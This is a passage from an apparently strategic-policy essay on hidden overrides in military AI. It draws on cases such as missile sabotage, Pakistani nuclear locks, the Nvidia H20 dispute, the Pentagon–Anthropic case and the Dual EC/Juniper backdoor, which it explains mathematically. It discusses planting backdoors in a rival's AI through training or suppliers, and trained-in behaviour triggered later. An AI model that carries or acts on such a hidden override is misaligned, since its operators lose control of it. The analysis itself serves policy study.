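*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* describes what may be the same effort without naming it. American eavesdroppers had discovered a vulnerability that would let the United States stop the Soviet high command from sending orders to its missile forces, submarines and air forces. The discovery led to a larger programme to find similar flaws, which included recording the voices of Soviet ground controllers so that the recordings could be used to mislead Soviet pilots in a war.

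Green and Long consider this an easy case for silence, because the advantage in a war might have been very large and the Soviets could probably have fixed the flaws without much trouble. The Soviets may have fixed them in their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. They could have learned of the programme from James Hall, a US Army signals analyst in Berlin who sold secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union from 1983 to 1988.

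The evidence is thin. Much of it comes from the intelligence service of a hostile state, and nobody has shown publicly when the Soviets made the repair or what prompted it. If the account is right, the United States got no deterrence from the capability and may have kept it for only a few years.

### Stealth aircraft

The United States handled stealth aircraft, which are very hard to see on radar, differently. The Soviets could read about the idea in Aviation Week in June 1975, within a year of the first concept studies. In August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced a technology that "alters the military balance significantly". He had motives besides deterrence. According to Mahnken, Brown was partly deflecting election-year criticism of the decision to cancel the B-1 bomber, and the programme would soon need budgets too large to hide. Even so, the Pentagon did not show the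 public its first stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, until November 1988, five years after it entered service. In the meantime, a toy company sold a model of an "F-19 Stealth Fighter" that looked little like the real aircraft.

So the Soviets knew roughly what stealth could do but not exactly how it worked. The United States apparently also fed them false details. French intelligence had obtained the Farewell Dossier, documents that revealed most of what the KGB was collecting on Western technology, so the Americans could tailor the deception to what the Soviets were looking for. In 1988 the CIA reported no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Green and Long conclude that the partial disclosure may have strengthened deterrence while the United States kept its advantage.

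The deception probably deserves only part of the credit. American intelligence had already predicted in 1985 that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable for at least another decade, because their sensors were limited, the network was huge and Soviet research was slow. The Soviets would have struggled to respond even with accurate information. Mahnken reports that they did increase their air-defence budget by 8% a year after the F-117 entered service, but it is hard to say whether stealth deterred them from doing anything.

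### North Korean missiles

"Left of launch" is the Pentagon's name for attacks that disable a missile before or during launch. In 2013 General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the US joint chiefs of staff, announced such a programme, which would use cyberwarfare, directed energy and electronic attack. He never mentioned North Korea, but a map with his policy paper showed a North Korean missile heading for the United States.

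*America's secret 'cyberwar' against North Korean missiles*, a March 2017 New York Times investigation carried by the Irish Times, reported that President Obama had stepped up cyberattacks on North Korea's missiles in early 2014. Its main evidence was that the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, had failed in 88% of its flight tests. The New York Times agreed to withhold details so that North Korea could not learn how to defeat the attacks. The result was similar to that of the minister's broadcast, since everyone heard that somebody might be able to disable the missiles, but not how.

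Kim Jong-un was already suspicious and had reportedly ordered an inquiry into American sabotage the previous autumn, but he kept testing missiles. North Korea had successfully launched three medium-range missiles in the eight months before the report, and Kim said he was in the final stage of preparing to test an intercontinental one. This is some evidence that suspicion did not deter him. But a failed test is much less serious than a failed launch in a war, so a government might keep testing a missile it would be afraid to depend on.

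It is also unclear whether the sabotage worked. Schiller and Hayes thought it improbable in *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?* (2017). If the Musudan was based on a Soviet missile of the 1960s, it may have had a mechanical guidance system, with no software to hack. Even if it used modern guidance, the attackers would have needed to know the code and get malware into it. A former National Security Agency expert quoted in Axios' *Experts say the U.S. could have cyber sabotaged North Korea's missile* thought the United States might have planted malware in parts that North Korea bought, where it would lie dormant until it detected flight or ignition. That would be a backdoor with a trigger, but no one Axios contacted could say for certain that sabotage had occurred.

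The 88% failure rate is weaker evidence of sabotage than it seems. New missiles often fail, and seven failures in eight launches would be enough to produce that rate. If such a missile failed 70% of the time without sabotage and 90% of the time with it, seven failures in eight would be only about twice as likely with sabotage as without. Even the agencies running the programme found it nearly impossible to tell whether sabotage had caused any particular failure, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea’s missile program shaken*.

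Lewis and Unal (2019) argue in *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* that it hardly matters whether the cyberattacks on North Korea's missiles were real, because believing such attacks are possible undermines the country's confidence in its missiles. They do not think this makes anyone safer, because a government that expects to lose its missiles in a conflict may fire them while it still can. B might likewise use its drones early if it believed that somebody would soon use the override.

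### What the tests imply for a hidden override

The key holder would probably struggle to replace an override. Planting it required access to B's AI during training, or to a supplier, and B would guard its next system more closely after discovering the override. B could often remove it easily, by closing a maintenance channel or restoring a clean version of the model. By both tests, the key holder should keep the override secret. Mahnken notes that states have kept electronic warfare and code-breaking techniques among their most heavily protected secrets because opponents can counter them quickly, and an override seems to belong in the same group.

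The advice changes if the override is losing its value anyway. If B plans to replace its AI next year, the key holder could announce the override now and get some political benefit from it. Mahnken calls this kind of demonstration a "divestiture". The key holder also loses less by disclosing an override if it has several, or if B has built its AI so deeply into its forces that replacing it would take years. In that last case, B would be in a similar position to the Soviets when they faced stealth aircraft.

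None of this restrains a minister who does not hold the key, because Green and Long's theory is about states protecting their own secrets, and A gives up no weapon of its own when it exposes someone else's override. Mahnken mentions in a footnote that states face a similar choice about revealing what they know of a competitor's weaknesses. He cites President Kennedy, who called Nikita Khrushchev's bluff by letting him know that the United States knew it was ahead in ballistic missiles. Khrushchev could not close that gap in a few weeks, but B might be able to remove an override in that time, so A's disclosure could mostly help B.

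A might also expose its own override by accident. Green and Long describe how the United States divides its most secret programmes into compartments, so very few people see all of them. Participants in classified war games sometimes have to trust that a capability exists without learning anything about it, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust". If one of A's intelligence agencies had planted the override, a politician who did not know about it could publicly warn about B's drones and ruin the agency's work.

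### Can a vague claim deter?

A could try to get the benefits of both revealing and concealing by telling B that its drones are compromised without saying how. Holmes makes the general case for this in his review of Green and Long. He objects that they use "capability" to mean hardware, when it should mean the ability to do something. Under his definition, a state can reveal that it is able to hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the missile's technical data. Green and Long had suggested something similar in 2017, when they recommended deception as a way to show a capability's effects and hide its mechanism.

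LaMonica summarises models of defence spending by Vicki Bier, Nikhil Dighe and Jun Zhuang in which partial secrecy can deter better than either full secrecy or full disclosure. For example, a defender can show how strong its defences are overall without revealing where the gaps are. By contrast, in Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori's model, more uncertainty about military strength generally makes war more likely. But Sartori told LaMonica that her models left out the opponent's ability to develop countermeasures, which matters a great deal for an override.

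It is hard to make B believe a vague claim. Libicki (2013), in *Brandishing cyberattack capabilities*, a report for the RAND Corporation, notes that cyberattack capabilities are hard to demonstrate in the way deterrence requires. But a state that only wants to spread doubt may not need a demonstration. According to Al Jundi's *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, a summary of the same report, suggesting that an attack has already corrupted a target's data can undermine the target's trust in that data. The minister does something similar to B. The claim about trust is an argument, not a measurement of how any government reacted.

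Besides Brown's announcement, spies, press reports and their own knowledge of radar gave the Soviets reason to take stealth seriously. B has no such evidence about its drones unless its engineers find some.

A could fake the evidence, as the United States once did. In its missile-defence tests of 1983 and 1984, the Pentagon planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close enough, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for this to work. For the fourth test, officials removed the explosives but illuminated the target to make it easier for the interceptor's sensors to find, and the interceptor hit it. Mahnken reports that Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously, though President Reagan's speeches and American technology in general must have contributed. The Pentagon ended the deception programme partly because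 discovery would have damaged the country's reputation for technological superiority.

Keeping the details vague also protects an override less than it protected stealth. The Soviet Union could not give up air defences, so it had to work out how stealth operated. If B has another AI that it trusts, it can switch to that one without knowing how the override operates.

### Disclosure, practice and imitation

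Mahnken thinks that the United States should disclose secret capabilities more deliberately. He quotes George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser: "There's no deterrence in a black [secret] program". Besides the speed and cost of countermeasures, Mahnken would have officials consider how much the competitor fears the capability, how its bureaucracy will respond and how quickly their own side can take the next step. For an override, the competitor's fear favours disclosure, because B could lose its whole fleet. The last consideration usually favours secrecy, because the key holder may have no second override ready.

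Mahnken's most useful argument for an accuser is that a state that has repeatedly hidden capabilities and then revealed them may lead rivals to suspect that it has more. If A proved that it had an override in B's drones, B could remove it and still distrust the replacement. The deterrent might then outlast the override, at least until B had a supplier that A could not plausibly reach. But Mahnken doubts that provoking a rival into wasting money would work as well against China as it did against the Soviet Union, whose economy was much smaller than America's.

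Holmes points out that a secret weapon may perform badly or not work at all if nobody has practised with it. The French developed the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, in such secrecy in the 1860s that they had little chance to work out how to use it, and Mahnken notes that it made little difference in the Franco-Prussian War. A key holder has the same problem, because it cannot rehearse on B's working drones without risking exposure. A routine update might have disabled the override months ago, so the key holder could sincerely but wrongly claim that it can ground B's fleet.

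In *Correspondence* (2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog responded to Green and Long, who then replied. The exchange concerned clandestine capabilities and the risk that technology spreads. Green and Long's two tests cover what the disclosing state could replace and what its target could counter, but not whether a third country could copy the idea. Copying could be a serious problem with an override. If A proved that somebody had planted one in a military AI, other governments would learn that the method works, and some of them might try it on A.

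## States that feared a supplier's hidden switch

Any state that buys foreign technology has to consider whether the supplier built a switch into it. Pakistan reportedly feared this about American locks for its nuclear weapons, China raised the concern about American AI chips, and in 2026 the Pentagon raised it about an American company. None of these buyers showed publicly that a switch existed, so the cases are fairly direct evidence of what suspicion does without proof. They differ from the minister's broadcast because the buyer itself was suspicious, whereas B hears the charge from a rival that wants B to stop using its drones.

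### Pakistan and the locks on its nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a code lock inside a nuclear weapon. A November 2007 New York Times report, reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2007), describes it as essentially a switch in the firing circuit. The user must enter a numeric code, which starts a timer for arming and detonation. Most PALs disable themselves after a fixed number of wrong codes, and some set off a small explosion that makes the warhead useless.

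According to Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist, the Americans first called the device a "Prohibited Action Link" and originally wanted it to control what their allies could do. The United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries, and the lock stopped the host's troops from firing them without a code from Washington. Those weapons were American, but a Pakistani general who thought that an American lock might give Washington a veto over Pakistani weapons was describing something close to the device's original purpose.

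PALs are also hard to inspect. Designers bury them deep in the weapon, and one designer compared bypassing a PAL to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". This makes a stolen weapon harder to use, but it also makes it harder for a buyer to check the lock for extra functions. Some PALs can already wreck the warhead, so a hidden kill switch would only need a secret way to trigger that function. The supplier would still have to get a signal to a warhead in a guarded store, which is a serious obstacle.

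The US government debated sharing its nuclear security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, after Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of the government's nuclear experts wanted to offer permissive action links (PALs) because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the world's most vulnerable to terrorists. Other officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons. The Clinton administration had refused to share PALs with China for the same reason.

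Government lawyers settled the matter by concluding that the transfer would violate both American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars the five nuclear powers it recognises from helping any other country, including Pakistan, acquire nuclear weapons. In *No PALs For Paks*, Lewis (2007) took the New York Times report as definitive confirmation that the United States had not shared the technology.

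In *Pakistan Coup Underscores Nuclear Dimension* (Defense News, 1999), Todd Sechser disputed the legal argument. He pointed out that the treaty does not expressly forbid aid to safeguard existing weapons, and proposed declassifying early safety devices for India and Pakistan to use. Washington had already worked around the law in the 1970s, when American scientists listened to French colleagues describe their warhead designs and told them only whether they were on the right track, a method known as "20 questions". Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wanted to share PALs with any country that acquired nuclear weapons, even Iran.

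The New York Times reported that the Pakistanis suspected any American technology in their warheads could include a secret "kill switch", but it didn't name a Pakistani who held this view. The best account from the Pakistani side is *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* by Khan (not A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who sold Pakistan's nuclear technology abroad). Khan is a retired brigadier who had worked in the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages the country's nuclear weapons. When Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, offered help in 2001, the division accepted training but declined technology, which it thought intrusive or likely to compromise the programme's secrecy. Pakistan would also have had to share details of its weapon designs to fit a permissive action link (PAL), and Khan writes that no country does that.

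Khan's reasons concern secrecy more than sabotage, though the two are hard to separate because anyone who knows how a warhead works is better placed to disable it. Even without this suspicion, the law would have kept American locks out of Pakistani weapons. But Pakistan would probably have refused PALs even if Washington had found a legal way to offer them, and in that sense the suspicion did block a safety device.

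### What the suspicion cost

The suspicion also slowed more ordinary help. By late 2007 the United States had spent just under $100 million on a classified programme to secure Pakistan's arsenal. The Stimson Center says Congress appropriated more than $100 million from 2001 to 2007. Much of the money went on fences, surveillance systems and equipment for tracking nuclear material. Pakistani officers suspected that the Americans really wanted to learn how to find the weapons and, if necessary, disable them, so the officers often would not show the Americans where or how they used the equipment. "You are never sure what you really accomplished", one former American official said.

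Pakistan's Foreign Office called the New York Times report distorted and exaggerated, according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007). The ministry described the cooperation as rudimentary training and basic equipment to stop smuggling at ports, within "red lines" that protected Pakistan's own controls. Khan similarly expected Pakistan to refuse foreign sensors at sensitive sites but accept them at bridges and border crossings. Pakistan seems to have accepted or refused American help based on how close it came to the weapons, because a compromised lock could disarm the country, a far greater harm than the embarrassment a compromised radiation detector at a port could cause.

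Even slight suspicion can justify refusing a lock, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a PAL would cut the chance that somebody steals and uses a Pakistani weapon from 2% to 1%. If Pakistan considers that disaster as bad as finding its arsenal switched off in a war with India, it should refuse the lock if it sees more than a 1% chance that the lock contains a switch and somebody would use it. If losing the arsenal in a war would be five times worse, a chance above 0.2% is enough. The United States might suffer from a stolen weapon but would lose much less than Pakistan if the arsenal failed, so American experts could sincerely consider the same lock an obvious improvement.

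Pakistan looked for substitutes, and its nuclear establishment claims to have built its own code locks, the Daily Times reported. McDermott (2009) wrote in *PALs for Pals* that Pakistani weapons still lacked PALs. Khan (2019) wrote in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* that they probably had some codes built in at assembly, which the Strategic Plans Division would release only after the country's leaders had authorised use. He doubted that the technical controls matched those of the United States or the Soviet Union in the Cold War. Outsiders have little way to settle this. Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the US joint chiefs of staff, told senators in 2009 that "we're limited in what we actually know" about the arsenal.

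The other substitutes are procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016) reports that at least two people, and perhaps three, must authenticate a launch code. One of the programme's leading scientists said in 2013 that Pakistan stores each weapon in three or four parts at three or four places. A thief who broke into one store would not find a complete bomb. But the Congressional Research Service warns that the nuclear core may be easier to remove from a disassembled weapon, and that more sites mean more places to break into.

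These procedures work best in peacetime. Since 2011 Pakistan has tested Nasr, a nuclear missile with a range of 60 to 70 kilometres, which would have to move close to the front in a war with India. Khan expects that in such a war Pakistan might assemble its weapons, disperse them and give field commanders instructions for what to do if they lost contact with headquarters. A good lock would be most useful then, because separate storage would no longer protect the weapons. But Khan also argues that a state that trusts its locks may be readier to disperse its weapons, which makes them easier to use.

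Fear of American intervention may also have created openings for thieves. After the September 2001 attacks, Pakistan's leaders did not know whether the United States would strike their nuclear sites if they refused to help against the Taliban. President Musharraf reportedly moved the arsenal to at least six secret new locations. Khan later complained that American talk of seizing the weapons deepened Pakistani distrust and could lead the country to prepare against foreign intervention when it should be reducing threats from within. John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, considered those internal threats real and was confident that "someone in Pakistan is very intent on getting their hands on it".

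Pakistan refused the foreign lock but kept its weapons. Its suspicion did not make it less willing to rely on them, because it could leave the suspect part out. B cannot do that if the override is in the model that flies its drones.

### China and Nvidia's H20 chip

The American company Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip with reduced performance, to sell in China under US export rules. The US government stopped the sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. Meanwhile, American politicians were looking for ways to track exported chips.

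On 15 May 2025 the Republican Bill Huizenga and the Democrat Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in the House. The bill would require manufacturers to add security measures that detect and prevent the smuggling of advanced chips, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours it. Tom Cotton sponsored a companion bill in the Senate. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips.

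On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned on its official WeChat account that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips, devices and software, and control them remotely with specific signals. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risks of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature, but it published no technical evidence of a switch in the H20.

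Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and that nobody could access or control them remotely. The denial was weak evidence, since a company with a secret backdoor would have said the same.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and even if the regulator had found a violation, it could have fined Nvidia at most about 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000). The greater danger for Nvidia was that the summons would lead to a formal security review. In 2023 the regulator reviewed Micron, an American memory-chip maker, and failed it within two months. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and companies not covered by the ban also became wary of Micron.

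In August 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, especially for government-related work, and asked some of them why they weren't buying Chinese chips. In November Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that large H20 orders had not materialised, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

In January 2026, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip. The Washington Examiner, citing Reuters, described this as a change of position by a government trying to balance its need for AI chips against its wish to develop its own.

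### Security or industrial policy?

Beijing had good reasons to voice suspicion of the H20 even if it did not believe the chip had a backdoor. Two US cabinet members had publicly said that the H20 was no longer advanced and argued that selling it would slow the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Scepticism about the H20 then spiked in China, according to Geopolitechs. A security warning would push buyers towards Huawei without a formal ban while Beijing and Washington were negotiating over trade.

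The decision on the H200 looks like evidence that industrial policy mattered more than fear of a hidden switch. Nvidia makes both chips, and the American tracking proposals concerned advanced chips in general. If the authorities had been convinced that Nvidia would hide a switch in one, they should have worried about the other too.

But a buyer who sincerely feared a hidden switch might also have refused the H20 and bought the H200, because a better product justifies a greater risk. Suppose a Chinese chip is worth 8 to a company, the H20 is worth 10 and the H200 is worth 20, and a hidden shutdown would cost 30. By the reasoning behind B's reliance threshold, the company should buy the H20 only if it puts the chance of a shutdown below 5%, but the H200 if it puts the chance below 24%. A company that put the chance at 10% would refuse the H20 and accept the H200, which is how the Chinese authorities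 treated the two chips.

FDD Action (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, as saying that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. McGuire was arguing for stricter controls, and his comparison doesn't apply to the H20, which was far from the best American chip. But the gap he describes suggests why China found it easier to be suspicious of the H20 than of everything Nvidia made.

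The state security ministry's advice also fits a real security motive, because it suggested Chinese chips and operating systems only for key confidential posts. A government that feared a hidden switch would sensibly start there and accept the risk of an online retailer using Nvidia chips. Probably both motives mattered, and suspicion was easiest to act on where a Chinese substitute was nearly good enough. In that part of the market, Chinese buyers largely replaced the H20 or did without it.

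The regulator named no channel, command or trigger, so the dispute gave intruders little information they could use. This makes the case a weak test of whether suspicion invites exploitation.

### Locating a chip and switching it off

The Chinese regulator mentioned tracking and remote shutdown together, but they require different capabilities in the chip. The simplest location checks don't involve the chip's electronics. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists audits or inventories at the buyer's site and periodic certification by an American company that all the chips are accounted for. It also lists checks in which the chip answers a message, or "ping", from a trusted server at a known location.

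The time a chip takes to answer a ping limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a random number and gets a correctly signed answer within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't make the signal travel faster. The obvious way to cheat is to extract the secret key the chip signs with and use it to run a fake chip in Singapore. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated checks based on such delays on Nvidia's H100 chips.

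None of this lets anyone stop the chip from working. A remote shutdown would also require a chip that stops on command or runs only with regularly renewed permission. The House Rules Committee (2025) also published a later draft, from August 2025, that would require only a mechanism "that permits location verification". A location check openly written into law is not a hidden override, because the buyer knows about it and nobody can use it to control the system.

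Chinese officials still had some grounds for concern. The July draft leaves room for the US government to choose other mechanisms. A location check can also require software or firmware that the supplier controls and the buyer cannot freely alter, and somebody could later use the same access to add a shutdown command. Even a check that did nothing else would give Washington some information about where China keeps its computing power. The bill shows that influential Americans wanted chips to do things their foreign owners might not like, which makes a backdoor in the H20 somewhat easier to believe in but doesn't show that there was one.

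Foster has said that Nvidia privately called tracking feasible. He has an interest in saying so, because the bill depends on it, and outsiders cannot check a private conversation. But Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had developed technology that could meet some of the bill's requirements, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. This does not contradict the company's denial in July, because a location check does not require a way to control the chip. However, to satisfy Congress, Nvidia has to show that it can track its chips abroad, and each demonstration makes Chinese buyers more nervous.

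The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and its competitor AMD, strongly opposed the bill and warned that rushed and unproven security features could undermine "global trust in American semiconductor technologies". Its members want to sell chips, but the H20 affair supports the warning, because Nvidia had to answer for a tracking requirement that Congress had not yet passed.

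The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in 2026. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, notes that the bill would also require chipmakers to report suspected diversion and the Commerce Department to study further methods. According to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, Senate negotiators were expected in mid-July to include it in the manager's amendment to the annual defence bill, a package of changes that the defence bill's managers put forward together. Much of the defence bill was still unsettled then, and Congress usually finishes it only in December.

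### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved a domestic supplier. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon was already using the company's model, Claude, for tasks such as processing intelligence when the two disagreed over limits on its use. After the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March.

In a court filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic could attempt to "disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior of its ..." before or during military operations if the company felt that its "red lines" were being crossed. The department called this an unacceptable risk, but did not say in the filing that anyone had found a switch.

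Anthropic denied that it had a kill switch. To support the denial, Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector business, told the court that company staff could not log into the Pentagon's systems and that any update needed approval from both the government and the cloud provider hosting the model, according to LLMBase. Axios reported that Anthropic said in a later filing that the Pentagon could test its models before deploying them.

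At a hearing in San Francisco in March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic could not change Claude once it was running on government systems. According to S&P Global, he argued that trust had broken down during the contract negotiations and that the company might manipulate future updates. Judge Rita Lin wondered why questioning the government's plans should lead to "suspicion that they might build in a kill switch".

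The argument about updates is stronger than the argument about a remote switch. A military that never updates its model avoids malicious updates but falls behind armies that do update theirs. If it accepts updates, its approval process protects it only when reviewers can recognise a harmful one. A developer could also train an unwanted behaviour into the model before delivery and need no access afterwards. Anthropic says its access is limited, but that would not rule out this kind of tampering, and the Pentagon's filing had mentioned changes made before an operation as well as during one.

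However, Anthropic's behaviour in the negotiations is poor evidence of secret sabotage. A company planning to betray the Pentagon would have had strong reason to accept its terms quietly, since an open refusal was bound to attract scrutiny. The Pentagon learned from the refusal that Claude might decline certain tasks. This is a real problem for a commander, and the appeals court later gave it great weight, but a commander can plan around a restriction that the supplier has announced.

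The Pentagon had another possible motive. In its complaint, quoted in OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026), Anthropic accused officials of retaliating against it for its views on AI safety and of trying to destroy its economic value. A judge later agreed that one of the two designations was retaliation, though the other still stands. As with the H20, the government stood to gain from announcing a security fear, here because the announcement put pressure on a supplier that was refusing its terms.

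The Pentagon's handling of Claude is more informative than what its lawyers wrote. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon moved to stop relying on it. In July the department issued an order to its contractors and then reversed it. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, kept using the company's technology.

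The department therefore stopped using Claude in some places and kept it in others. Replacing it was not simple. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to remove their restrictions for government users in unclassified settings, but Claude had been the only model permitted in some of the Pentagon's work, according to Built In. A more compliant substitute might still have been worse for an agency that depended on the best available model.

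The fear could still have been sincere despite the NSA's conduct. An agency that uses a model to look for software flaws can survive a day without it, but a unit that relies on it in battle may not. The Pentagon could reasonably have accepted more risk in the first case. But if it had seriously believed that Anthropic was likely to sabotage its models, it would have been odd to keep them in an intelligence agency that holds so many secrets.

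This makes such announcements hard for a foreign government to interpret. China could read in a public filing that the Pentagon considered Claude an unacceptable risk, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the whole department had stopped using it. A rival that attacked B because B's officials had called their own AI unsafe could make the same mistake.

The litigation also gave outsiders a little information about how they might get into Anthropic's models. To show that it had no kill switch, Anthropic had to explain publicly who approves updates to its models and who hosts them. A capable intelligence service probably knew this already, but a supplier accused of hidden access may have to defend itself by describing the real routes into its system, which also informs potential intruders.

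## A suspected backdoor that intruders took over: Dual EC and Juniper

The suspicion about Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the NSA, had stronger grounds than the fears of Pakistan, China and the Pentagon. Researchers explained in 2007 how it could contain a backdoor, and in 2012 intruders exploited the same weakness in firewalls made by the American company Juniper Networks. This is the best historical test of the claim that suspicion invites misuse, although the order of events is weaker evidence for that claim than it seems.

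### How a public constant can hide a key

Encryption needs keys that nobody else can guess. Computers can't easily produce enough true randomness, so most encryption software starts from a small secret number, called the internal state, and uses a fixed formula to expand it into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who learns the state can run the same formula and work out later keys.

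Dual EC's formula uses two public constants, P and Q. They are points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but working out which number somebody used is practically impossible. In simplified form, a generator in state s outputs sQ and then moves to a new state, sP. An observer who sees sQ can't work out s. But suppose whoever chose the constants picked a secret number d and made sure that P = dQ. Multiplying the output by d then gives

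d × sQ = s × dQ = sP,

which is the generator's next state. The real generator holds back a few bits of each output, but in Juniper's version an attacker would need to try only 65,536 possibilities to fill them in.

So d works as the key to a backdoor. Nobody can tell from P and Q alone whether anyone knows d, because a Q made with a secret d looks just like a random one. The only way to reassure outsiders is to generate the constants by a method they can check.

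### From the standard to the disclosure

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets security standards for US federal agencies, worked with the NSA on the standard that included Dual EC. The NSA supplied Dual EC's constants, and participants knew by 2005 that these could hide a backdoor. In *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, a NIST presentation from after the scandal, Kelsey recalled that this possibility "didn't seem like a real threat". The drafters kept the NSA's constants but let implementers generate their own in a verifiable way, which nobody did as far as Kelsey knew. NIST published the standard in June 2006.

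In August 2007, Shumow and Ferguson explained the attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, a short talk at a cryptography conference, and objected that the standard did not state where Q came from. That November, in a Wired essay, *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, Schneier (2007) told readers not to use the generator "under any circumstances". NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw Dual EC. The computer scientist Edward Felten recounts this in his assessment for *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's outside advisers.

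In October 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to the software of its NetScreen firewalls, which also encrypt traffic between a customer's sites. Juniper used its own Q and has never shown how it produced that value. As a further safeguard, it meant to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) found that a programming error skipped this step. The same release also increased the length of a random number, from 20 bytes to 32, that the firewall sends openly at the start of each connection. An attacker needs about 26 bytes to exploit Dual EC. The paper could not determine from the software alone why Juniper made these changes together.

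In 2012 somebody replaced the Q in Juniper's source code with another. The change affected only that constant and the expected answer to a self-test. Juniper then distributed the altered software to its customers in official releases that August and September. To test whether such a swap was enough to decrypt traffic, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper firewall and installed a Q of their own. According to *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a later version of their analysis, they could decrypt a connection using only its recorded traffic.

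In September 2013 the New York Times, drawing on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the NSA had designed Dual EC to be breakable. Within days, NIST advised against using it. In October Juniper assured customers that its firewalls were safe because they used the company's own constant and the second generator. In fact, the firewalls had been using the intruders' constant for more than a year, and they did not use the second generator.

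NIST (2014) removed Dual EC from its draft guidance in April 2014. On 17 December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code that could let an attacker decrypt its customers' traffic. Juniper's first fix restored its old Q, and the company agreed to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' findings.

### Who changed the constant

Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) attributed the change to APT 5, a hacking group with links to the Chinese government. It cited an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation. Juniper had told members of Congress in 2020 only that a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" was responsible. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. The NSA told a senator's staff in 2018 that it had a "lessons learned" report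 on the affair, but later said it could not find the report.

Bloomberg's attribution is plausible but rests largely on anonymous sources. Its account of the break-in is more useful here. The hackers first stole a file of source code from an engineer's computer. They soon returned, got into the server where Juniper prepared new versions of the software, and changed Q. Juniper noticed the theft in 2012 but thought the hackers only wanted its trade secrets.

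### Did the suspicion prompt the takeover?

The intruders changed the number that Shumow and Ferguson had warned about, and by 2012 anybody could read how to exploit it. But the order of events doesn't show that the warning led to the attack. Juniper adopted Dual EC fourteen months after the warning, so any takeover of its firewalls through Dual EC had to come later, whatever caused it.

The 2007 warnings also couldn't have led anyone to Juniper, whose firewalls did not yet contain Dual EC. The much stronger suspicion in 2013 came after the takeover. Neither Bloomberg nor Checkoway and colleagues found any record of why the intruders chose this target.

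The rival explanation is that the intruders wanted to get into Juniper's firewalls anyway and found Dual EC when they read the code. The firewalls were an obvious target because Juniper's customers included major banks, nine of the ten largest telecommunications companies and the US Defense Department. Bloomberg reports that by 2011 British intelligence had secret ways into at least 13 NetScreen models. Somebody also added a hidden master password to the firewalls that had nothing to do with Dual EC. Bloomberg says the same hackers did this in 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues trace the password to a release from April 2013. Intruders who could insert a password like that did not need a suspected backdoor as a reason to attack.

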